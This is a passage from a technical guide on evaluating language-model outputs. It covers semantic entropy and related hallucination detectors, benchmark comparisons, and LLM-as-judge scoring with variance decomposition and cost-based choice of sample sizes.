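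Semantic entropy works best on short questions, so this method splits a long response into claims and asks short questions about each one. This requires many more answers from the model. With about seven claims per biography and, say, two questions per claim and three answers per question, one biography needs 42 extra answers. The method also checks only what the response states. If a response about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, the method can't detect the omission because there is no claim to check. Advice and fiction also contain much that isn't a factual claim.

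### Similarity as a matter of degree

Semantic entropy treats two responses as either the same or different in meaning, so a response that names the right protein but the wrong mutation counts as no closer to the correct one than a response about another drug. Several newer methods instead measure how similar each pair of responses is and use that number directly.

One way to do this is to put the pairwise similarities in a k-by-k matrix and divide every entry by k. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to 1 and replace the group shares in the entropy formula. The result is called von Neumann entropy. If the similarity is 1 within the three groups in the sotorasib example and 0 between them, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90 as before. If responses in different groups have a similarity of 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.71.

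Graph methods add a smoothing step. They treat each response as a point and weight the link between each pair by similarity. They then spread similarity along the links, so two responses that both resemble a third count as somewhat similar to each other. If $W$ is the matrix of weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each response's total weight, the smoothed matrix is $e^{-t(D-W)}$, where $t$ sets how far similarity spreads. Kernel language entropy (Nikitin et al., 2024) gets the weights from an entailment model.

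*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) gets the weights from distances between embeddings instead. Over 30 combinations of six models with about 7 billion parameters and five question sets, EGKE had an average AUROC of 0.793, the highest of the methods compared. But it was about even with ordinary semantic entropy in individual comparisons, so its main benefit is speed. The two methods also score on different scales, so a threshold chosen for one can't be reused for the other. With the paper's setting of $t = 0.3$, ten identical responses have an EGKE score of about 1.30, and ten unrelated ones have a score of 2.30.

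Radial dispersion is simpler. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, convert each response into an embedding $u_i$ of length 1, compute the average embedding $\bar u$, and add up the distances from it:

$$\text{RDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert u_i - \bar u \rVert_1$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. A variant gives more weight to responses that the model considered more probable. On two science and two arithmetic datasets, with four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.79 for plain radial dispersion, 0.80 for the weighted variant, and 0.70 for semantic entropy. The share of responses that didn't give the most common answer reached 0.76. The graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond were hard for every method. Radial dispersion reached 0.63 to 0.68 on them, and semantic entropy was at chance. With one of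 the models on these questions, sampling ten responses instead of five raised radial dispersion's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.68, and sampling 20 brought no further gain.

Radial dispersion also scores each response by its distance from the average. When Nguyen and colleagues used this score to pick one answer out of ten, the answer closest to the average was right 62.8% of the time, a percentage point better than the best competing method. Using the score to estimate risk requires care, because if four responses contain harmful instructions and one is a refusal, the refusal is the outlier.

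A third kind of method adds the model's token probabilities, where the provider reveals them. Pawar and colleagues tested several:

- TopK averages the model's uncertainty about each token and adds the variation in confidence between responses.
- CoCoA multiplies how improbable a response was by how much it differs in meaning from the others.
- A trained classifier, which they call Stacked, combines both kinds of information, but it needs responses that someone has already labelled as right or wrong.

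### How the methods compare by task

The table gives Pawar and colleagues' AUROCs for GPT-5.4, computed from ten responses per prompt (20 for the cheques). They grouped responses by the similarity of their embeddings rather than with an entailment model. The trained classifier is the version of Stacked that uses eigenvalues.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | CoCoA | TopK | Trained classifier |
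|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.580 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.670 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| Summaries of invented financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.694 | 0.560 | 0.630 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Answers found in a passage (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.621 | 0.745 | 0.660 |
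| Multi-part questions on regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.685 | 0.625 |
| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.812 | 0.808 |

These datasets are small, with 30 to 200 examples each, and on every one the leading method's confidence interval overlaps with another method's. Across all 26 combinations of model and dataset, some version of Stacked led or tied for the lead in 11, while semantic entropy or one of its graded variants did so in one.

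In the cheque and summary rows, semantic entropy was at chance, while von Neumann entropy, computed from the same embeddings, reached 0.774 and 0.750. The responses evidently differed in some informative way, but the grouping threshold hid it. A cheque for the wrong amount may differ from the right answer by one digit, which barely changes the embedding. When a digit or a date decides whether a response is dangerous, it is safer to extract that detail and compare it exactly.

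*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that covers 17 datasets and more kinds of task, but it tests smaller models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The methods that compare responses used five per prompt. The next table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models. Perplexity measures how improbable a single response was, so it needs no repeated sampling. The two probes are classifiers that read the model's internal states. One learns to predict semantic entropy, and the other, SAPLMA, whether the response is true.

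| Method | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Science problems | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, embeddings | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
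| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Probe for truth (SAPLMA) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Summarization is the closest of these tasks to open-ended writing, and no method in the table scores above 0.63 on it. Scores near 0.50 may also overstate performance. None of the more than 500 results in the benchmark's main comparison is below 0.50, although a method that performs at chance should score below 0.50 about half the time.

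Semantic entropy's poor result in mathematics conflicts with other work. Nguyen and colleagues found that it scored 0.84 and 0.80 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, with Llama models of 8 and 3 billion parameters. *OpenHalDet* tested the same two models on SVAMP and a similar dataset and found an average of about 0.51 for each model. This may be because the models in *OpenHalDet* wrote out their reasoning. Two correct solutions that take different steps may not imply each other, so semantic entropy would put them in different groups. Whatever the cause, a gap this large means that the implementation can matter more than the choice of method.

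If a response ends in a number, a letter or a short name, the evaluator can extract it instead of comparing meanings. Arana and colleagues did this in the study described earlier, and the entropy of the extracted answers predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy. The two AUROCs were the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and differed by 0.03 for GPT-4o. But their version of semantic entropy also grouped extracted answers by exact match, so the similar performance is little evidence about free text.

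Very small models may need separate treatment. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy was higher for correct responses than for wrong ones, the opposite of what is expected. A simpler measure, the overlap between the claims in five responses, still worked to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.638.

### When a model repeats the same error

The most serious objection to all these methods is that agreement doesn't show that an answer is true. For example, semantic entropy did no better than chance on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that when Llama 3 8B gave a wrong answer to a SQuAD question, all ten of its responses were identical about 12% of the time. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, all responses fell into one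 group for 39% of wrong answers on AmbigQA and up to 99% on the financial summaries, though the coarse grouping may partly explain these figures.

Such errors put a ceiling on the AUROC. If a share $f$ of failures has zero entropy, the best possible result comes when every success also has zero entropy. Those failures then tie with every success and count as half, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

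With $f = 0.99$, the ceiling is 0.505, so semantic entropy can't be useful for the financial summaries, no matter how many prompts the evaluator tests. With $f = 0.39$, the ceiling is about 0.81.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that arbitrary errors are common enough to be worth detecting even if other errors are missed. As evidence, they point out that semantic entropy outperformed the classifier trained on internal states, even though the classifier can in principle detect other kinds of error too. That was a fair argument for the models they tested, but it isn't conclusive for newer ones. On GPT-5.4, semantic entropy performs at or near chance on four of the seven tasks in the table.

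Another option is to look at token probabilities, since a model can repeat an answer ten times while assigning lower probabilities to some of its words. When all responses fell into one group, TopK scores were typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets Pawar and colleagues used. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these wrong answers had a lower TopK score than the typical right answer. Some errors are both consistent and confident, so comparing the model's own responses will not reveal them.

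Training can make this worse by narrowing the range of answers a model gives. A chat model trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers may learn to favour one answer and repeat it even when there is little basis for it. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) tested three models before and after such training. They measured how well differences in meaning between the main answer and sampled answers identified poor answers. The prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.51 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.48 to 0.33 for Qwen 3 8B, and from 0.63 to 0.21 for Gemma 3 4B. The training also changes how accurate the models are and how they phrase answers, so narrowing may not explain the whole drop.

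Li, Dai and Li tried to reverse the effect. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters either on several wordings of each correct answer or to prefer varied lists of answers over repetitive ones. Afterwards the responses varied more in wording in every case, but they varied more in meaning mainly when the model was wrong. Semantic entropy's AUROC rose in 26 of 27 comparisons with the original models. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.78 to as much as 0.82. Some of the gain didn't come from variety. Ordinary training on single answers raised Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80 on the same questions, and the full method raised it to 0.84. A company that trains its own model could use this method, but an outside evaluator can't, because the retrained model is no longer the one people use.

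Raising the temperature is easier, where the provider allows it, but the results are mixed. Averaged over the versions of Stacked, increasing the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA. An evaluator can still use responses drawn at a higher temperature than the product's as a warning signal, as long as they don't also use them to estimate the product's failure rate.

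### When disagreement is harmless

The opposite objection is that many tasks have several good answers, so responses can disagree without any of them being wrong. One question in AmbigQA asks about the size of a criminal jury. This varies between jurisdictions, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct. A model that gives all four equally often has a semantic entropy of at least 1.39, even though none of these answers is wrong.

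Disagreement can still provide some information on such questions. Semantic entropy's AUROC on AmbigQA was 0.623 for GPT-5.4, which is weak but no worse than on questions with a single answer. Wrong answers to ambiguous questions are probably still more likely to vary than right ones. Harmless disagreement is a bigger problem when the evaluator needs to keep false alarms rare, since each instance above the threshold takes up a reviewer's time.

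The evaluator can avoid some false alarms by deciding in advance which differences matter. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, where some responses gave the full date and others only the year. The method grouped the two kinds of response separately and flagged a likely confabulation, though all the responses were correct. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on what the user needs. For medical advice, the evaluator might extract only the dose and whether the response tells the user to see a doctor, then group the responses by those two details. Differences in tone, order and examples would then have no effect on the entropy.

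Measuring disagreement in meaning doesn't help with a poem or a story, where no detail has to be the same each time. For those, the evaluator has to score each response directly.

### The cost of comparing meanings

Ten responses make 45 pairs ($10 \times 9 / 2$), and checking every pair in both directions takes 90 entailment checks. The number of checks grows roughly with the square of the sample size. Twenty responses need up to 380, and 100 need up to 9,900. Comparing each response with only one member of each group avoids most of these checks when there are few groups. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 take 12 to 22 pairwise comparisons, depending on which group appears first. If all ten responses agree, the evaluator needs nine comparisons, and if all ten differ, the evaluator needs all 45.

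The compute needed to check whether responses agree in meaning depends on the method. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier, which compares a pair of responses in less time than the main model needs to generate one token. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with human raters, but each check then requires a request to a language model, and 1,000 prompts could require up to 90,000 requests. Methods based on embeddings need only one embedding per response and compare the embeddings with simple arithmetic.

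Generating the responses usually takes more computation than comparing them. *OpenHalDet* found that methods that sample repeatedly consistently needed more computation than those that read a single response, and that perplexity did at least as well as semantic entropy on every task in the table. An evaluator who wants only a warning signal should therefore try perplexity first, if the provider reveals token probabilities. An evaluator who is already sampling many responses to estimate a failure rate can measure disagreement with little extra computation.

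Once trained, probes avoid repeated sampling. Sakai and colleagues estimate that a probe for semantic entropy removes an overhead of 5 to 10 times the computation needed for a single response. But a probe needs access to the model's internal states, which rules out most commercial models, and its performance varies. In *OpenHalDet*, the probe for semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.65 with Qwen3 8B. The truth probe did better overall, but it needs labelled responses, and it was trained and tested on the same kinds of question. A similar classifier from Farquhar and colleagues was less accurate on questions from a different dataset.

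Beam search replaces random sampling with a systematic search. At each step the software keeps the few most probable partial responses and extends them, so all the finished candidates are different. Fadeeva and colleagues found that with random sampling, 30% to 50% of very short answers were duplicates of earlier ones. Beam search improved the prediction rejection ratio for all six models they tested, for example from 0.51 to 0.54 for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, and three to five candidates were enough to get most of the benefit. The advantage disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens, so beam search offers little for open-ended responses.

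Beam search also requires token probabilities, and it doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model asked for the capital of Victoria, Australia, answers "Canberra" in all five random samples, and beam search assigns that wrong answer a probability of 0.90. Beam search's candidates aren't random draws, so the share that are harmful doesn't estimate how often users would get a harmful response. A harmful response with a probability of one in a thousand would probably not be among the candidates.

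## Scoring the responses with a judge model and dividing the budget

To score a response directly, the evaluator gives a judge model the prompt, the response and a rubric, and the judge returns a number or a label. The evaluator then has to summarize the scores and decide how to divide the budget between sampling new responses and judging existing ones again.

### Rubric, scale and format

A rubric states what each score means. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rate explanations of how risky different kinds of merchant are for a payment network. Their rubric had five criteria, each scored from 0 to 10. For accuracy, 0 to 3 meant incorrect, 4 to 6 meant that at least two causes of risk were missing, 7 to 8 meant mostly correct, and 9 to 10 meant fully correct. For completeness, the judge checked whether the explanation covered five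 topics at each of five risk levels, then converted the score out of 25 to a score out of 10.

In one example from the paper, the completeness scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 over ten scoring passes, while those for the other four criteria had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.31. Counting topics probably leaves less room for variation than rating quality, but the completeness scores also averaged 9.8 out of 10, which limits how much they can vary. A rubric for harmful medical advice could use the same approach: 0 if following the advice can't hurt anyone, 3 if it leaves out a minor precaution, 7 if it could cause serious injury, and 10 if it could easily kill.

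The choice of rubric and scale can matter more than the number of judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, scored responses to the same prompts from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, in two ways: with a generic rubric and a 0 to 5 scale, and with MT-Bench's own instructions, a 1 to 10 scale and reference answers. The second method raised the share of score variance that came from differences between the tested models from 4.8% to 8.4%. It also cut the number of judges needed for a conventional level of reliability from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per call.

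A judge can also give a simple pass or fail. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that these verdicts can rank models by failure rate without any hand-labelled responses, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model and flags true failures more often than acceptable responses. The model with more flagged responses is then the one that fails more often. With three or more score levels, the ranking can't generally be recovered, even from unlimited data. For example, one model might get mostly middle scores and another a mixture of high and low ones. Which is worse depends on how the judge misuses the middle score, and that can't be determined from the scores alone.

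A pass/fail label doesn't record how severe a failure is, so the evaluator can't use it to compute an expected loss or the average of the worst cases. A graded score with a threshold fixed in advance gives both a failure rate and a measure of severity. The evaluator needs some human labels to check what the judge's scores mean.

The judge can score one response at a time or compare two. In *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that six judges assigned to their own verdicts on MT-Bench. It averaged 65.4% for single scores from 0 to 9 and 79.7% for comparisons. Some of this gap may arise because a comparison has three possible verdicts (first, second or tie) and a score has ten. Comparisons can also be biased by the order of the responses. In Anand's tests, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often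 when the judge saw its response first. More importantly, comparisons can't measure how often a model fails, because the preferred response may still be dangerous. The judge should therefore score each response separately when estimating risk.

### The average score and the most likely score

A judge model samples its score from a probability distribution, just as the tested model samples its response. A judge might give a probability of 0.6 to a harm score of 0 and 0.4 to a score of 8. The most likely score is 0, but the mean is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$. An evaluator who runs the judge once at temperature 0 gets the 0 and doesn't see that a score of 8 had a probability of 0.4.

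Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these two summaries on pairs of responses where people had already chosen the better one. The mean identified the preferred response more accurately in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test set. When GPT-4o scored single responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench, one of the test sets, from 84.0% to 88.0%. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

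The most likely score did worse largely because it produced ties. GPT-4o gave both responses the same most likely score in 17% of pairs, and Llama in 35%. On those pairs, comparing the means still identified the right response about 70% of the time. GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs when the scale had 99 levels instead of 9.

Asking the judge to reason before giving a score narrowed the distribution of its scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When the researchers used the mean score, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning did help small judges choose directly between two responses. For example, Prometheus 2 7B was right 75.4% of the time on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without.

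A judge that reasons before scoring can produce a narrow distribution over scores and still be inconsistent between runs. Once it has written that a response "contains a dangerous dose", a high harm score is almost certain, but on another run it might overlook the dose. The probabilities of the final token don't show this variation because it arises in the reasoning. The evaluator therefore has to run the whole judgment several times and average the scores.

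Running the judge repeatedly is also the practical method for most current models, since many reason by default and many providers don't reveal token probabilities. The average of m runs estimates the mean of the judge's score distribution. The 2025 tests used older judges and measured preference rather than harm, so the improvement may not be the same size with current judges and harm scores, but the argument against relying on the judge's single most likely score still applies.

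An evaluator who wants a failure rate should record both the mean score and the number of judge runs that reached the failure threshold. With a threshold of 7, the response above passes on its mean of 3.2, even though 40% of judge runs would flag it.

### Two prompts with the same average

Suppose a judge scores ten responses to each of two prompts for harm. Prompt A's scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9. Prompt B's are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3.

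| Summary | Prompt A | Prompt B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.6 | How much harm does a response do on average? |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 0.7 | How much do the responses differ in harm? |
| Share at 7 or above | 0.1 | 0 | How often does a response count as a failure? |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 5.5 | 2.5 | How harmful are the worst responses? |

The standard deviations divide by $k - 1$ instead of $k$, because the ten responses are a sample from all those the model could give. (The table of small examples near the start divided by $k$.)

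If the harms are small and proportional to their severity scores, such as wasted staff time, a company can use the mean and treat the two prompts as equal. If a score of 9 means that someone could die, the share of responses scoring 7 or above matters more, and only prompt A has a problem. But ten responses per prompt are far too few to estimate that share precisely. The mean of the worst fifth is useful when harm keeps growing beyond the threshold, but here it uses only two responses per prompt.

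As in the earlier table, the standard deviation doesn't show whether most responses are harmful or harmless. It is more useful for planning, because it determines how many responses the evaluator needs for a precise average.

Prompt A's results depend heavily on one score, the 9. Without it, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.8, and prompt A would look safer than prompt B. If the judge gave the 9 by mistake, the evaluator would be worrying about the wrong prompt.

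### Separating response differences from judge noise

The variance of the scores for one prompt has two sources. The responses really do differ in harm, and the judge would also give different scores to the same response. If each response gets one score, the two variances add up:

$$\text{observed variance} = \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_J^2$$

Here $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between responses and $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores when it scores one response repeatedly. With $\sigma_R^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_J^2 = 1$, the observed variance is 5. If all the responses were identical, the scores would still have a variance of 1.

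Judge noise can be larger than this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges scored the same responses 50 times, and judge noise made up 44.7% of the total variance.

One score per response can't separate the two sources, because any mixture of them could produce the same numbers. The solution is a nested design, with k responses and m judge runs for each:

1. Have the judge score every response at least twice, in separate requests.
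2. Compute the variance of the scores for each response. The average of these variances estimates $\sigma_J^2$.
3. Average the scores for each response, and compute the variance of the k averages.
4. Subtract $\sigma_J^2/m$ from that variance, since averaging m runs leaves that much judge noise in each average. The remainder estimates $\sigma_R^2$.

For example, suppose the judge scores each of four responses twice, giving 0 and 2, 3 and 3, 4 and 6, and 7 and 7. The variances within the pairs are 2, 0, 2 and 0, and their average, 1, is the judge variance. The response averages are 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a variance of 6.67. Subtracting half the judge variance, 0.5, gives a response variance of 6.17, or a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

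Four responses are too few for reliable estimates, so an evaluator should compute both variances for many prompts and average them. For a single prompt, step 4 can even give a negative number, which evaluators usually replace with 0. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) did this for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench. The responses may still differ in quality when the estimate is set to 0, but by too little to measure against the noise.

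Each repeated judgment has to be a new answer generated in a separate request. When Anand first ran repeated judgments, the software that passed on the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier answer in 99.8% of cases, and the measured judge variance was exactly zero. Anand found the problem because the log included an identifier for each answer, and the copies had the same one. Asking a judge to "score this ten times" in a single request doesn't work either, because the later scores can depend on the earlier ones. The prompt the Visa team printed appears to do this, so the small standard deviations above may understate the noise.

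Separate runs with the same instructions measure only part of the uncertainty. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score on both runs. That judge would have passed any test of repeatability, even if its scores were bad. The main study instead had the judge score 210 responses with three wordings of the instructions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends a similar design that also varies the judge. An evaluator can reword the rubric between the m runs so that the variance across runs includes sensitivity to wording.

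Judge noise also makes the worst responses look worse than they are. Suppose ten responses are equally harmful and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The two highest scores will average about 1.3 points above the true score because they have the largest upward errors. Averaging four judge runs per response before choosing the worst two cuts the excess to about 0.6. The overall mean doesn't have this bias, since errors in both directions cancel out.

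### Averages over many prompts

For an average over n prompts, a third source of variance matters: some prompts lead to more harm than others. If $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between prompts, the variance of the overall average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nkm}$$

More prompts reduce all three terms, more responses per prompt reduce the last two, and more judge runs per response reduce only the last.

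Ten responses to one prompt are therefore not ten independent observations of the model's overall risk. They all share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. With $\sigma_P^2 = 3$, $\sigma_R^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_J^2 = 1$, ten responses to each of 100 prompts, judged once, give

$$\frac{3}{100} + \frac{4}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000} = 0.035$$

and a standard error of 0.19. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 scores as independent would divide the total variance of 8 by 1,000 and report a standard error of 0.09, less than half the true value. One response to each of 1,000 prompts really would give 0.09.

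The evaluator can avoid the mistake by averaging all the scores for each prompt, computing the standard deviation of the $n$ prompt averages, and dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$. The result includes all three terms without estimating any of them separately.

Extra responses to each prompt help more when the prompts resemble each other. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues estimated a prompt variance of 1.53, a response variance of 0.27 and a residual of 1.49 that includes judge noise. With these values, five responses to one prompt give about as much information as 1.7 responses to different prompts. The prompts in MindEval, a set of simulated therapy sessions, resembled each other more, and the same calculation gives 3.4.

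The balance changes when the evaluator compares two models on the same prompts. A hard prompt is usually hard for both, so most of the prompt variance cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in such comparisons, the variance between responses is typically larger than the remaining variance between prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference was about 11 percentage points if the evaluator ignored the pairing and drew one response per problem. It was 2 to 4 points if the evaluator used the pairing and averaged over many responses.

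The formula doesn't include a judge's consistent leniency or harshness, and more sampling with the same judge doesn't reduce it. When one judge scored one response per prompt on MT-Bench, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in Zhu and colleagues' average scores. Paying every judge to score every response would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. The first judge scores the first response, the second judge scores the second, and so on, starting again after the last judge.

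Rotating judges across responses takes no more calls than using a single judge. With five judge runs per prompt, a single judge picked a different best model than the full panel in 51% of repetitions. This fell to 27% when all five judges scored one response, and to 20% when they were rotated over five responses. However, rotation removes only the average differences between judges, so any error they all share remains.

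### How many times to judge each response

For a single prompt, the variance of the average score is

$$V = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{m}\right)$$

With a response variance of 4 and a judge variance of 1, as before, five responses judged four times each give a variance of $(4 + 0.25)/5 = 0.85$ and a standard error of 0.92. That takes 25 calls, 5 to the tested model and 20 to the judge. Ten responses judged once each give a variance of $(4 + 1)/10 = 0.5$ and a standard error of 0.71 with only 20 calls. With five responses, even a noiseless judge would leave a standard error of 0.89, because most of the uncertainty comes from which responses the model happened to give.

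Calls don't all cost the same, so the best design depends on prices. Let $c_R$ be the cost of a response and $c_J$ the cost of a judge run. A budget $B$ for one prompt pays for $k = B/(c_R + m c_J)$ responses. Substituting this into the formula for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_R^2 c_R + \sigma_J^2 c_J + m\,\sigma_R^2 c_J + \frac{\sigma_J^2 c_R}{m}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where their sum is smallest:

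$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2\, c_R}{\sigma_R^2\, c_J}}$$

If a response and a judge run cost the same, the example gives $m^* = \sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, so the evaluator should judge each response once. Because m must be a whole number, a second run is worthwhile only if $m^*$ is above $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With these variances, that requires a response to cost more than eight times as much as a judge run.

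The same reasoning shows how many responses to draw per prompt when prompts cost money. If a new prompt costs $c_P$ and each response is judged once, the best number for the overall average is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{(\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_J^2)\, c_P}{\sigma_P^2\,(c_R + c_J)}}$$

When prompts are free, as with logged conversations, one response per prompt is best. If an expert charges $5 to write each prompt, and a response with its judgment costs 5 cents, the variances from the earlier example give $k^* \approx 13$ responses per prompt.

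*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing the budget between a cheap judge and a more expensive model whose scores serve as labels. The cheap judge cost about a sixteenth as much. The best design would have labelled about 17% of the responses, but the study labelled only 5%.

These formulas give the most precise average. An evaluator deciding whether to block or release particular responses needs an accurate score for each one, so it makes sense to judge some responses more often than others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) assigns each new judge run to the response with the highest $\sigma_i^2/m_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the judge's variance on response $i$ and $m_i$ is its number of runs so far. Over time, each response gets runs in proportion to its variance.

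For example, suppose the judge's variances on three responses are 4, 1 and 1, and the budget is 12 runs. With four runs each, the first response's average score has a variance of 1. With 8, 2 and 2 runs, all three averages have a variance of 0.5. Equal shares would take 24 runs to get every variance down to 0.5. Saha and colleagues found a similar reduction on real data, where their method needed about half as many runs as the closest practical alternative for the same worst-case error. The variances are unknown at the start, so the method first runs the judge a few times on every response. It then uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance, because two scores can match by chance even when the variance is high.

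### A full bill

In an example test with 200 prompts, Claude Fable 5.2 writes the responses and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judges them. A judge from another company is less likely to favour the tested model's style. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the tested model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12.

Assume that a prompt has 300 tokens and that the model generates 1,000 tokens per response, including any reasoning. The judge reads 1,500 tokens, made up of the rubric, the prompt and the response, and writes 300. By Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about 0.75 English words, so the prompt has about 225 words. The costs are then:

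- Response: $300 \times 8/10^6 + 1000 \times 40/10^6 = 0.0424$ dollars
- Judge run: $1500 \times 2/10^6 + 300 \times 12/10^6 = 0.0066$ dollars

A response costs 6.4 times as much as a judge run. With the same variances as before, $m^* = \sqrt{6.4/4} \approx 1.27$, so one run per response is still best. The table compares several designs. The last row uses GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs a tenth as much as Terra, and assumes it is no noisier. The standard error is for the average score of one prompt.

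| Design for each prompt | Responses | Judge runs | Total calls | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 responses judged four times | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | $68.80 | 0.92 |
| 7 responses judged once | 1,400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | $68.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 responses judged once | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | $98.00 | 0.71 |
| 9 responses judged twice | 1,800 | 3,600 | 5,400 | $100.08 | 0.71 |
| 10 responses judged four times by Luna | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | $90.08 | 0.65 |

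Sampling five responses and judging each four times costs less than sampling ten and judging each once, even though it takes more calls, because generating a response costs much more than judging it. But sampling seven responses and judging each once gives a smaller error than the five-response option for about the same money.

Nine responses judged twice cost about $2 more than ten judged once and give the same precision. The second run also makes it possible to measure the judge noise, so two runs are a sensible default when the variances are unknown. Alternatively, a pilot with 20 prompts, five responses per prompt and two judge runs per response would cost $5.56 and let the evaluator estimate the variances before planning the main test.

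Luna's low price raises $m^*$ to 4. The saving is worthwhile only if Luna is accurate enough, since averaging repeated runs reduces its noise but not its bias.

Both companies charge half price for batches of requests that can wait, which would reduce the $98 to about $49. They also offer discounts on repeated input such as the rubric. These discounts are safe because the judge still writes a new answer each time instead of returning a stored one, like those that misled Anand.

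Running an agent can cost much more than judging its output. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5 costs $0.705. If Terra read a 20,000-token record of the session and wrote 300 tokens, a judge run would cost about $0.044, a sixteenth as much. With the same variances, $m^*$ would be 2. Ten sessions for each of 200 tasks would cost $1,410, and judging each session twice would add about $174.

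## Checking whether the judge is repeatable and accurate

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same response the same score on every run, and accurate if its scores match those that careful people would give. A judge that passes every response is perfectly repeatable but doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. An evaluator can measure repeatability by running the judge again on the same responses, but needs human labels to measure accuracy.

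### Measures of agreement

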